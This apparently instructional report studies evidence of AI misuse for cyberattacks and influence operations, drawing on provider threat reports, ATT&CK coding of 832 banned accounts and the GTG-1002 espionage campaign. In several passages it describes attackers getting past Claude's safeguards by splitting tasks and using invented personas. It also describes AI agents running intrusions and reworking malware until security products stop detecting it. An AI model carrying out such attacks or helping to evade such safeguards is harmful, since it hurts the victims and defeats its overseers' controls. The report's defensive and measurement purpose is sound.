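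Finally, Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. It describes them as its "most notable and novel" findings and warns that they are not typical. A full set of banned accounts, such as the 832 that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, is more representative, but it still includes only people whom the company caught.

### What OpenAI could establish in its 2026 reports

OpenAI published reports on misuse in February, June, August and October 2026, and the strength of the evidence varies a great deal between cases.

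The weakest evidence is what criminals typed about themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Scammers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate, and so do propagandists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that, in the October case, Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for even if they had played no part in them.

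Evidence from outside the model can make such claims more credible. Another user in the February report, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a campaign against dissidents. One scheme was to fake a dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Lyngaas notes in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (2026) that Voice of America had written about false rumours of the dissident's death in 2023.

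This user also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Hostile hashtags also appeared on a Japanese artists' forum as Takaichi took office. If the user had not returned, OpenAI might have counted the refusal as having prevented the misuse.

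The June and August cases had little reach. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Most posts from the tariff campaign drew little or no response. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how an investigation of AI-written posts led to something much larger, a supposed expert institute in Israel whose website carried copied academic work. This campaign also seems to have reached small audiences.

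The Russian operation in October was the first OpenAI had placed in Category Five, because politicians in several countries had apparently commented on its claims. It ran a fake research centre in Latin America with local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Yet Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be the employees' own research rather than AI output. An Iranian operation in the same report placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under invented bylines, but the social media comments it generated with ChatGPT drew almost no audience.

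Across these cases, reach depended mainly on how the operators distributed their material. OpenAI reported in February that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, largely because some accounts were more popular. In a threat model for propaganda, this evidence supports a higher estimate of posts per operator but gives little support for a higher estimate of harm per post.

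OpenAI also found signs that the October operation was connected to Politology, the organisation that Anthropic had linked to the radio station in Bangui. If both companies are right, each saw only the part of Politology's work that passed through its own models.

### Whether outsiders can check the reports

Critics say that company reports are selective and impossible to verify. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an unnamed X user who accused Anthropic of saying "more stuff that cannot be verified" and the media of repeating it. The complaint is partly justified. Anthropic said that the institution behind a grant application on the chikungunya virus had added to its suspicions, but did not name the institution. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October operations or which outlets had published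 the Iranian articles.

Companies may also choose cases that suit them. OpenAI's June report covered only campaigns that opposed data centres and US technology policy, one of which had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. The company said plainly that the campaigns had little effect, but justified reporting them by what they revealed about the operators' intentions. Readers can't tell which other operations OpenAI found that spring and left out.

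In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, the research firm Forrester agrees with critics that the reports are marketing, meant to show customers that the provider detected the misuse, stopped it and improved its guardrails. But Forrester argues that only the providers can see this activity, so security teams that dismiss the reports lose warnings they cannot get elsewhere.

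Outsiders can check some of what AI companies report about misuse. Anthropic publishes technical traces for several of its cyber cases, such as attackers' network addresses and domains, which defenders can look for in their own records. In another of its cases, Russian spies tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, a method Microsoft had described in its own account in July 2026. OpenAI's February report describes a scam in which fake lawyers offered to recover victims' lost money, and the FBI had already warned the public about it. Outsiders cannot check how much the model contributed or how many cases the company left out. A published case is therefore fairly good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

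### Keeping data or protecting privacy

Providers could learn more by storing every conversation and reading more of them. But most users have done nothing wrong, and they ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. If providers delete them, however, investigators lose the history. OpenAI could make sense of the Chinese campaign's status reports only because it could compare several of them over time.

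Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced in December 2024, is an attempt to study conversations without having people read them. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations whose features are similar.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without identifying details, and the system drops groups that are too small.
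4. The system arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio is good at finding patterns that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts that used very similar prompts to produce search engine spam. Each prompt looked harmless, so a filter that judged them one at a time would have passed them. To ban such accounts, authorised staff have to trace the group back to individual users, which gives up some of those users' privacy.

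The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides rare misuse. If three terrorists asked about a chemical mixture, their conversations would be too few to form a group or would be lost in a large group about chemistry homework. Urania, a system that Google researchers proposed in 2025, strengthens the privacy protection with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single conversation, including a lone attacker's, can noticeably change the results. These methods suit common misuse such as spam and fraud, while rare and severe misuse requires filters that examine each conversation.

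OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved business customers "zero data retention", which means the company does not keep prompts or answers after the model has replied. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives. But if a tip comes a month later, as it might from a group like All Eyes on Wagner, investigators will have no prompts or answers to review. They also cannot connect ten harmless-looking requests that someone spread over ten days.

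A provider can compromise by keeping everything for a few weeks, keeping only the conversations that a classifier flagged, or keeping the classifier's verdicts without the text. Deleting everything after a few weeks makes slow projects harder to detect. Keeping only flagged conversations prevents investigators from finding misuse that the classifier missed. With only the verdicts, investigators can tell that something happened but not what. The best compromise depends on the threat model. A provider worried about novices who spend months on a weapon needs a longer record than one worried about bulk spam.

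### Evidence from attacked networks

Security firms that investigate break-ins have a record of what the attacker did to the victim, which AI providers lack. Sometimes they can also show that the attacker used AI. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model during an attack to get new code. More often, investigators have to infer AI's role from hints such as activity too fast for a human. Many victims never investigate that deeply. According to the US justice department, victims report only about 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

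Google is unusual in having evidence from both sides, because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after a break-in. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the group's own research. The September and November editions show what each kind of evidence adds.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case Mandiant reported in September, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and installed a team of AI agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties. The agents scanned for weak systems, fixed their own errors and kept changing network addresses. Because they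 worked from the victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses.

The same edition reports that a Chinese-linked espionage group was using Gemini to design a framework that would examine a target, reason about it and act. Google disabled the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the framework. Mandiant could not have found this case, because there was no victim to call for help.

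Other attackers leave only part of their work in Gemini's logs, or none of it. One Chinese-linked group switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex while writing exploits and deceptive emails, so each provider had a record of at most part of the work. Another, which attacked US medical facilities, used hacked cloud systems to host its own model, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. No AI provider would have had a record of that model's use.

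In September Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later it reported the first exploitation without a human in the loop. The evidence came from a server an attacker had left exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The server held a system called exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw the update fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. The system was connected to several companies' models and to local ones. Notes in Russian described it as a pilot, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

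The November edition contained several other findings:

- Criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups used freely available attack frameworks such as ARTEX, about which the FBI had issued a warning on 13 November.
- Thieves broke into cloud accounts to use the victims' AI models, in some cases running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day.
- A suspected North Korean group altered the settings of Claude Code, a programming tool, inside companies it had already broken into, so that starting the tool would download a backdoor.
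- A contractor was building a platform to run more than 100,000 fake social media accounts, which it planned to sell to its own government and to foreign clients.

Google found the exploit_agent server because an attacker was careless, so the date of the discovery can't be taken as the date such attacks began. In September, the same month Google made its more cautious statement, Anthropic described operations in which agents attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. The two companies may have seen different attackers. They may also mean different things by "autonomous", since people in Anthropic's cases still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anyone combining the two accounts first needs a single definition of "autonomous" to apply to both.

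Google counted 22 exploits in August 2026 of software flaws that had no patch yet, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase fits a forecast that AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, but the count alone does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

Google also made a prediction that later evidence can test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that it expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or by mid-May 2027.

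### Criminal forums, journalism and incident databases

Criminal forums show what attackers want and what they will pay. Google found underground shops selling stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for. Falling prices would suggest that access was getting easier to obtain, a trend no single provider could see in its own logs.

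Forum posts are less reliable evidence than payments. The essay on visibility cites a study by Dupont and colleagues of criminals' conversations from January to July 2025, in which participants were mostly sceptical that AI helped with cyberattacks. Those views may be out of date, and many participants are poorly informed. Sellers also exaggerate, and the most capable attackers rarely discuss their work on forums. Even public exploit code can mislead. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP were released on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, according to Help Net Security.

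Journalists can interview victims, trace money and visit places, none of which a provider can do from its logs. But they prefer stories that are new or dramatic, and they often depend on the companies for their facts. The articles by CNA and Antoniuk both describe OpenAI's October report, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

Public incident databases have the same problem, because they rely largely on news reports. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the world's news. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity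 of harm. This makes the entries easier to analyse, but it cannot add cases that the database lacks.

The databases are public and cover many kinds of harm, which makes them useful for finding misuse that a threat model left out. They are much less useful for measuring trends, because if the number of deepfake frauds in a database doubles, the cause may be more fraud or more news coverage. Misuse that a provider stops early rarely becomes news, so precursors are mostly missing unless the provider publishes them. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, which may fill part of this gap.

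### Whether this visibility will last

Providers have logs of misuse only while attackers use the models they host. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can monitor its use. The essay on visibility lists three developments that would each push attackers toward open-weight models: these models become about as cost-effective for attacks as hosted ones, providers' safeguards become too strict to work around, or most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

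Some attackers have already moved to models they run themselves. The group that attacked US medical facilities hosted its own model, and the Chinese campaign against dissidents relied partly on locally run Chinese models. Others still try hard to get access to models hosted by AI companies. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The operators in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to write about American AI even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI could not explain why.

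Evidence from victims may become harder to obtain too. Google says that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the traces they leave help defenders recognise them. As AI gets better at hiding its activity or imitating a human attacker, investigators will lose some of those traces. Criminals may also move their discussions from forums to private channels.

The essay presents capability evaluations as more promising, since they do not depend on attackers making mistakes, although evaluators struggle to make tests hard enough for new models. To preserve evidence of real attacks, it recommends that governments fund better forensic tools and decoy systems that attract AI agents and record what they do. It also proposes a public exchange where AI providers and cloud companies would pool their signals, so that someone could piece together evidence of an attack spread across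 several services.

Until something like that exists, a provider that wants to know where its banned users went needs at least one source with different gaps in coverage.

| Source | Who holds it | What it records | What it misses | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs and investigations | AI companies | Requests, answers and planning before any harm | Open-weight models, other providers' models, what happens after the user leaves | Stolen keys, users' boasts, the company's choice of cases to publish |
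| Privacy-preserving analysis such as Clio | AI companies | Common patterns across many conversations | Rare misuse, content that the company did not store | Errors in the model's summaries and groupings |
| Investigations of attacked networks | Security firms, victims, police | What attackers did and what damage followed | Failed attacks, victims who never investigate | Hidden or faked signs of AI use |
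| Criminal forums | Forum members and those who monitor them | Tools for sale, prices, opinions | Capable attackers, links to particular attacks | Exaggerated advertising, uninformed talk |
| Journalism | News outlets, investigative groups | Victims' accounts, identities, effects in the world | Misuse that nobody talks about | Preference for dramatic stories, reliance on company statements |
| Incident databases | Non-profits, universities, the OECD | Public cases across many kinds of harm | Most precursors and anything that never became news | Changes in media attention, repeated coverage of one case |

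## Classifying observed misuse: a study of 832 banned accounts

Suppose an investigator at an AI company finds that a user asked a model to sort passwords copied from a hacked firm's server. The threat model for ransomware includes the number of crews, the number of attempts and the chance of success at each step. The investigator has to decide which of these figures the case bears on before using it to change any of them. The passwords suggest that the crew had already broken in and was preparing to spread through the network, so the case is evidence about spreading, not about breaking in.

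Murray and colleagues built their ransomware scenario from steps in MITRE ATT&CK, so anyone who describes real cases in the same terms can compare them with the forecast step by step. A provider that sorts cases under other headings, such as "malware", "fraud" and "hacking" from a usage policy, can't make this comparison. If its "hacking" cases doubled, nobody could tell whether crews were getting in more often or doing more once inside, which the threat model assigns separate figures.

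ATT&CK has two main levels. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, describes it as a common language for defenders. When a provider and a security firm hold different parts of the evidence, a common language lets each say which stage of the attack its part belongs to.

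Coding a case means replacing its description with labels like these, which loses most of what the investigator knew. "Phishing" covers both a clumsy mass email and a message that took a week to prepare. The label doesn't show which action came first, how long the attack took or whether it worked. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, has found a similar problem among defenders. A company can have alarms for a high share of ATT&CK techniques and still have gaps, because an alarm may detect only some of the ways to carry out a technique.

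### Choosing and coding the accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified cyber misuse by accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of these accounts and the company's investigators had found others. The researchers included only the 832 accounts with enough detail to identify the users' techniques.

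The 832 accounts are a non-random subset of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. A user banned after one blunt request for malware probably left too little activity to classify, while someone who worked on an attack for weeks left plenty. The sample therefore probably overrepresents persistent users, which would make the average banned account look more active than it was.

For each account, the team summarized the activity, picked out the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to codes in version 18 of ATT&CK. For example, if a summary showed that a user asked for a program to copy saved passwords and then asked how to hide it from antivirus software, the account would receive codes for developing malware, stealing credentials and disguising files. Any activity left out of the summary would also be missing from the codes.

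The study recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 different techniques and all 14 tactics. The average of about 16.7 observations per account is very close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so each observation seems to record that an account used a technique, regardless of how often. Someone who asked for malware once would count the same as someone who asked every day for a month.

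The codes also describe what people used Claude for, which is not always what they did to a victim. An account with a code for stealing data may belong to someone who stole a lot of it, or to someone who wrote a program to do so but never ran it.

### How the ARiES score works

Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 to decide which ones deserved the most attention. This AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) is the sum of three parts.

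| Part | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to enable the requested harm, and access through tools that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

"Vulnerability" here mostly concerns the AI model, not the victim's computers. Claude graded each user's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. The total places an account in the low, medium, high or critical tier.

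#### Adding or multiplying

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the product is zero if any of them is zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential part fails. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases defenders should look at, including those where one part was absent or unclear.

The three invented accounts below illustrate the difference. The last column shows the product of the parts, each divided by its maximum, on a scale of 0 to 100.

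| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who has accidentally made malware that can spread by itself | 0 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 0 |
| A self-declared criminal with working malware and no known victim | 30 | 25 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| A small-time intruder who has damaged one firm | 18 | 19 | 18 | 55 | 17 |

If the three parts of the score are multiplied, an analyst will overlook the hobbyist and the criminal, even though the hobbyist has shown that the model will build something dangerous for a person who wasn't trying to, and the criminal may soon find a victim. Adding the parts keeps both in view, but it gives all three accounts the same score of 55 when each needs a different response. The provider should fix its safeguards in response to the hobbyist, ban the criminal and warn the firm that the intruder damaged. An analyst can't tell from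 the total which response fits, and so needs to keep the three parts alongside it.

#### Why the score is not a probability

Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not as predictions of whether an attack will succeed. A score of 80 does not mean that an account is 80% likely to cause harm, or twice as likely to do so as an account with a score of 40. The three parts of the score have maximums of 35, 35 and 30, which reflect a judgement about how much each part should matter.

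To turn the scores into probabilities, researchers would have to follow many accounts, record which led to harm, and compare the results at each score. This would be difficult for Anthropic because it bans the accounts and then can't see what the people behind them do.

The score also mixes the likelihood of harm with its severity, which a threat model keeps separate, so an average ARiES score should not serve as the chance that an attempt succeeds in the ransomware formula. The underlying counts are more useful for the threat model because they at least show which steps of an attack people want help with.

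### What people used Claude for

Most of the help was for preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, and 560 of those used it for malware. About 65% of accounts got help disguising files or code, and about 55% got help disabling or weakening security software. Overall, 84% of accounts involved some form of avoiding detection.

Far fewer accounts used Claude to operate inside a victim's network. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one breached machine to others on the network. Guru and colleagues also found few attacks on cloud infrastructure, even though such attacks are common in ordinary cybercrime.

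The figures are good evidence that people want AI's help with preparation, but much weaker evidence that AI can't help once an attacker is inside. Anthropic may have banned many users before they got that far, Claude may have refused their requests, or they may have preferred tools they already had.

#### Skill and range as warning signs

Attackers' technical skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly correlated with the ARiES score, though security teams often judge attackers by both. Guru and colleagues found a correlation coefficient, *r*, of 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two quantities rise together perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in risk scores that each measure accounts for, which is about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques.

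Skill is part of the score, so the team removed it before calculating that correlation to avoid comparing skill partly with itself. Removing skill did not change the order of the six highest-scoring accounts.

One reason for the weak relationship is that unskilled users now use almost as many techniques as skilled ones. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives an average of about 16 for the least skilled group and about 20 for the most skilled. The relationship may be stronger among attackers in general, because the sample includes only people who did something bad enough for Anthropic to ban them, and leaving out milder cases tends to weaken correlations.

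The stage of the attack was a better sign of risk. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted risk as well. Stealing credentials and accessing machines remotely were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample.

But some of this gap may come from the scoring. Guru and colleagues give activities such as lateral movement the highest risk weight. Removing this weight, as they did with skill, would show how much of the ten-point difference remains.

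#### Changes over the year

The share of accounts with a score in the medium tier or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Over the same period, the use of AI to find accounts inside a breached system rose by 8.9% and to automate data theft by 6.2%. Its use to develop attack capabilities fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. These shifts fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

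The jump from 33% to 56% still needs careful interpretation because it depends on where the medium tier begins. If many accounts in the first half were just below that threshold, a rise of a few points in their scores would have moved a large group into the medium tier. The average score in each half would be a steadier measure.

In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya interprets the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses of AI. The firm also warns that the most capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's models altogether. Avoidance could also explain the fall in phishing, because people who want deceptive emails may have switched to a cheaper model that writes them well enough.

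Evidence from victims can help here if it uses comparable categories. Mishcon de Reya cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 31% of data breaches now begin with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers write exploits, but the figure covers all breaches, whether or not they involved AI.

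### The campaign that looked ordinary

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002. MITRE describes the attackers as probably linked to China and lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical firms and government bodies. The attackers split their work into small tasks and invented personas to get past Claude's safeguards.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025), AI carried out 80% to 90% of the attack, while people chose the targets and oversaw the main decisions to escalate. Several break-ins succeeded. Anthropic's tests had already shown AI's cyber abilities doubling every six months, but its announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says that what stood out was how quickly those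 abilities had evolved at scale.

The campaign got the maximum ARiES score of 100. It succeeded against only some of its targets, which again shows that the score isn't a probability. The attackers used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

The campaign stood out because Claude conducted most of the attack instead of giving advice. It examined networks, chose what to try next, used the credentials it found to reach other systems, and adapted when it met something unexpected. A person directed the final removal of data. ATT&CK had codes for the separate actions, but none for an AI system choosing and linking them.

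Suppose two attackers use the same ten techniques. One asks a chatbot about each technique and spends three weeks on a single firm. The other gives an AI agent a list of thirty firms and lets it use all ten techniques on each within a few days. Both attackers get the same ten codes. The difference matters for a forecast because the threat model includes the number of attempts per actor, which is one for the first attacker and thirty for the second.

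This gap was not visible in the coding, because all 13,873 observations fitted a category and no leftover cases suggested that one was missing. Analysts can find this kind of failure by looking for cases with similar codes that investigators judge very differently. Anthropic's investigators already knew how unusual GTG-1002 was, but someone with only the technique codes would have had no reason to pick it out.

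#### Two codings of one campaign

Different people can also code the same events differently. MITRE's own coding of GTG-1002 has 26 entries, while Anthropic's has 30 techniques. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement, but its entries omit the techniques that Guru and colleagues recorded for reaching other machines. A researcher looking for the study's best warning sign could therefore find it in one coding but not the other.

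Anthropic could consult its own records, so the two organisations had different evidence, which probably explains some of the disagreement. A provider can measure the rest by having two people separately code the same sample of cases and reporting how often they agree.

#### Whether AI direction needs its own category

There is a reasonable case for leaving ATT&CK as it was. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that the catalogue describes behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. The programme for *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, MITRE's conference on the catalogue, lists a talk in which the speaker argued that new technology and a fascination with novelty create the illusion that attackers' behaviour has changed.

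This position is sound for someone who has to detect a break-in, because a stolen password works the same way whether a person or an AI agent enters it. It is less helpful for someone who has to forecast how many break-ins one crew can attempt, because that number depends largely on speed and cost. Guru and colleagues propose a compromise in which ATT&CK would keep its techniques and add categories that apply across all of them, for autonomous decisions and for chains of actions that an AI system directs.

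ATT&CK has some entries for the use of AI. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* covers attackers who use chatbots to research their targets, and MITRE's *Generate Content* covers written or visual material that attackers may make with AI. Both mostly concern preparation for an attack. In October 2026, version 20 added more AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, but the summary in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) does not mention a category for an AI that directs a whole operation.

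A catalogue that admits only techniques confirmed in real intrusions will inevitably lag somewhat behind attackers. Vishal Thakur, who works at the software company Atlassian, has built an open alternative for plausible techniques that nobody has yet observed. According to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026), it ranks entries by how well supported they are, from working demonstrations down to ideas in academic research. The framework is still at version 0.1, but its principle is useful for any threat model. A team that predicts AI-directed attacks should create a code for them before the first case arrives.

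New categories also make it harder to compare results over time. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its category for avoiding detection into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The original category was the largest in Anthropic's study, which came out five weeks later and still used the old version of ATT&CK. Comparing the 84% figure with a later year will require recoding one set of cases, which is possible only if the provider has kept the summaries as well as the codes.

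A provider can add a few fields of its own to each case without waiting for MITRE, and connect them to the quantities in its threat model.

| Extra field | What it preserves | Quantity it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose each next step | Whether a person or an AI system directed the attack | Attempts per actor |
| Number of targets and time spent on each | How far one person's work stretched | Attempts per actor |
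| Order of actions and last stage reached | Where the attack stopped | Chance of success at each step |
| Confirmed result | Whether anyone suffered harm, and how much | Harm per success |
| Coder's notes | Anything that has no category yet | Possibly one that the threat model lacks |

### Whether attacks directed by AI have spread

When Anthropic published the study in June 2026, it expected to see "much more" of this orchestration as AI agents improved. It gave no number and no date, so later evidence can't test the expectation strictly. If it was right, people other than state-backed spies should at least have begun to carry out such attacks.

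They have. In the cyber section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes finding the GTG-1002 way of working in every class of attacker that it investigated:

- **State espionage.** A Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, altered the malware until they no longer did.
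- **Organised crime.** Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate collected login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.
- **A mixed group of students and others.** Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, while a separate set of 13 agents gathered intelligence on a schedule.
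- **Political activism.** The French-speaking hacktivist who relied on stolen API keys pursued 42 organisations alone and got inside at least 14 of them.

This is partly because attackers no longer have to build the surrounding software themselves. Several used free frameworks that reproduce much of what the GTG-1002 attackers built.

These cases are good evidence that the method has reached new kinds of attacker, but a selection of notable and novel cases would contain many AI-directed attacks even if such attacks were rare. The timing also weakens the test. The hacktivist was active in the spring, before the June study appeared, so Anthropic may have known about some of this activity when it stated its expectation.

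This problem is less serious because some of the evidence comes from outside the company that made the prediction. Google separately found a server on which AI was choosing, writing and launching exploits without a person involved, and reported that criminals and suspected spies were using freely available attack frameworks.

#### Autonomy and harm

Attackers in the September cases varied widely in how much they delegated. Some used Claude as an engineering assistant, some had it carry out attacks while they chose each target, and others let groups of agents run for hours or days. Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, especially whom to attack and how to make money from the results.

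More autonomy didn't always mean more harm. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. A provider that measured risk by autonomy instead of the number of techniques could therefore misjudge it again by overlooking a careful human attacker with a valuable target. Autonomy mainly affects how many attacks a person can run and what each one costs, while the damage still depends largely on the victim and the stolen data.

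Anthropic also reports that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen credentials, exploiting unpatched systems and sending deceptive emails. Many of these cases would look as ordinary as GTG-1002 did if they were coded only in ATT&CK.

The company goes further and concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The hacktivist's results support this, but the group with the undergraduates is a less convincing example because one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Nobody knows what any of these people would have achieved without AI, so the cases are better evidence of how much one attacker can now do than of how many new attackers AI has created.

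#### What this changes in the forecast

In the ransomware scenario, a ten-person crew made 200 attempts a year before AI, or 20 per person. The hacktivist, working alone, pursued 42 organisations in about a month. Murray and colleagues found that an increase in attempts per actor was never the main reason risk rose in their scenarios. The September cases suggest that forecasters should revisit attempts per actor before the other quantities.

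One case, chosen for its novelty, isn't enough to estimate the new figure. Murray and colleagues also count the launch of an exploit as an attempt, and the hacktivist's pursuit of political groups and media outlets may not always have involved one. Coding another large set of banned accounts would give a better estimate, with each account coded for whether AI directed several stages of an attack and how many targets it attacked. Anthropic could then replace "much more" with a forecast such as 10% to 20% of coded accounts in the second half of 2027, and a result of 3% or 40% would show the forecast was wrong.

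## Estimating how much misuse occurs when much of it goes unseen

Suppose Anthropic codes another large set of banned accounts in late 2027 and finds that AI directed 15% of the attacks. That figure would cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, but a forecast also has to account for those it missed, who may be far more numerous and may work quite differently.

### Recorded cases and true cases

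The two numbers are related by a simple equation:

Recorded cases = true cases × detection share

Say a provider records 100 cases of AI-assisted extortion one year and 150 the next. These records are consistent with different trends, depending on what share of cases the provider detected. If it detected 10% in both years, extortion grew by half, from 1,000 cases to 1,500. If it detected 10% in the first year and 15% in the second, there were 1,000 cases both times and only detection improved. If the share it detected fell from 10% to 5% because criminals learned to hide, cases tripled to 3,000.

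The same recorded count is consistent with infinitely many pairs of true count and reporting probability, as *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) points out, so analysts need other information to estimate the share of misuse that is detected. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of cyberattacks in general become public, though the share varies with the victim's revenue, its industry and the type of incident. AI misuse needs a separate figure for each kind of misuse and each source, because a provider might notice half of the spam operations on its own service and none of those that run on a downloaded model.

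The detection share also rises and falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine, and the paper considers this growing underreporting the stronger effect. The detection share falls when attackers switch to open-weight models. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) also describes attackers who buy access to hosted models from resellers with pools of fraudulent accounts, so the provider has the requests but doesn't know who sent them. Either change could make a provider's count fall while misuse rises.

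Even if the share of misuse that gets detected stays the same, estimates need to account for growth in AI use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, split a recorded count into exposure to AI, the harm per exposure and the chance that someone reports the harm. If AI use doubles while the actual number of extortion cases rises by half, harm per use falls by a quarter. Both figures are useful, because the police have more cases to deal with even though each use is less harmful on average.

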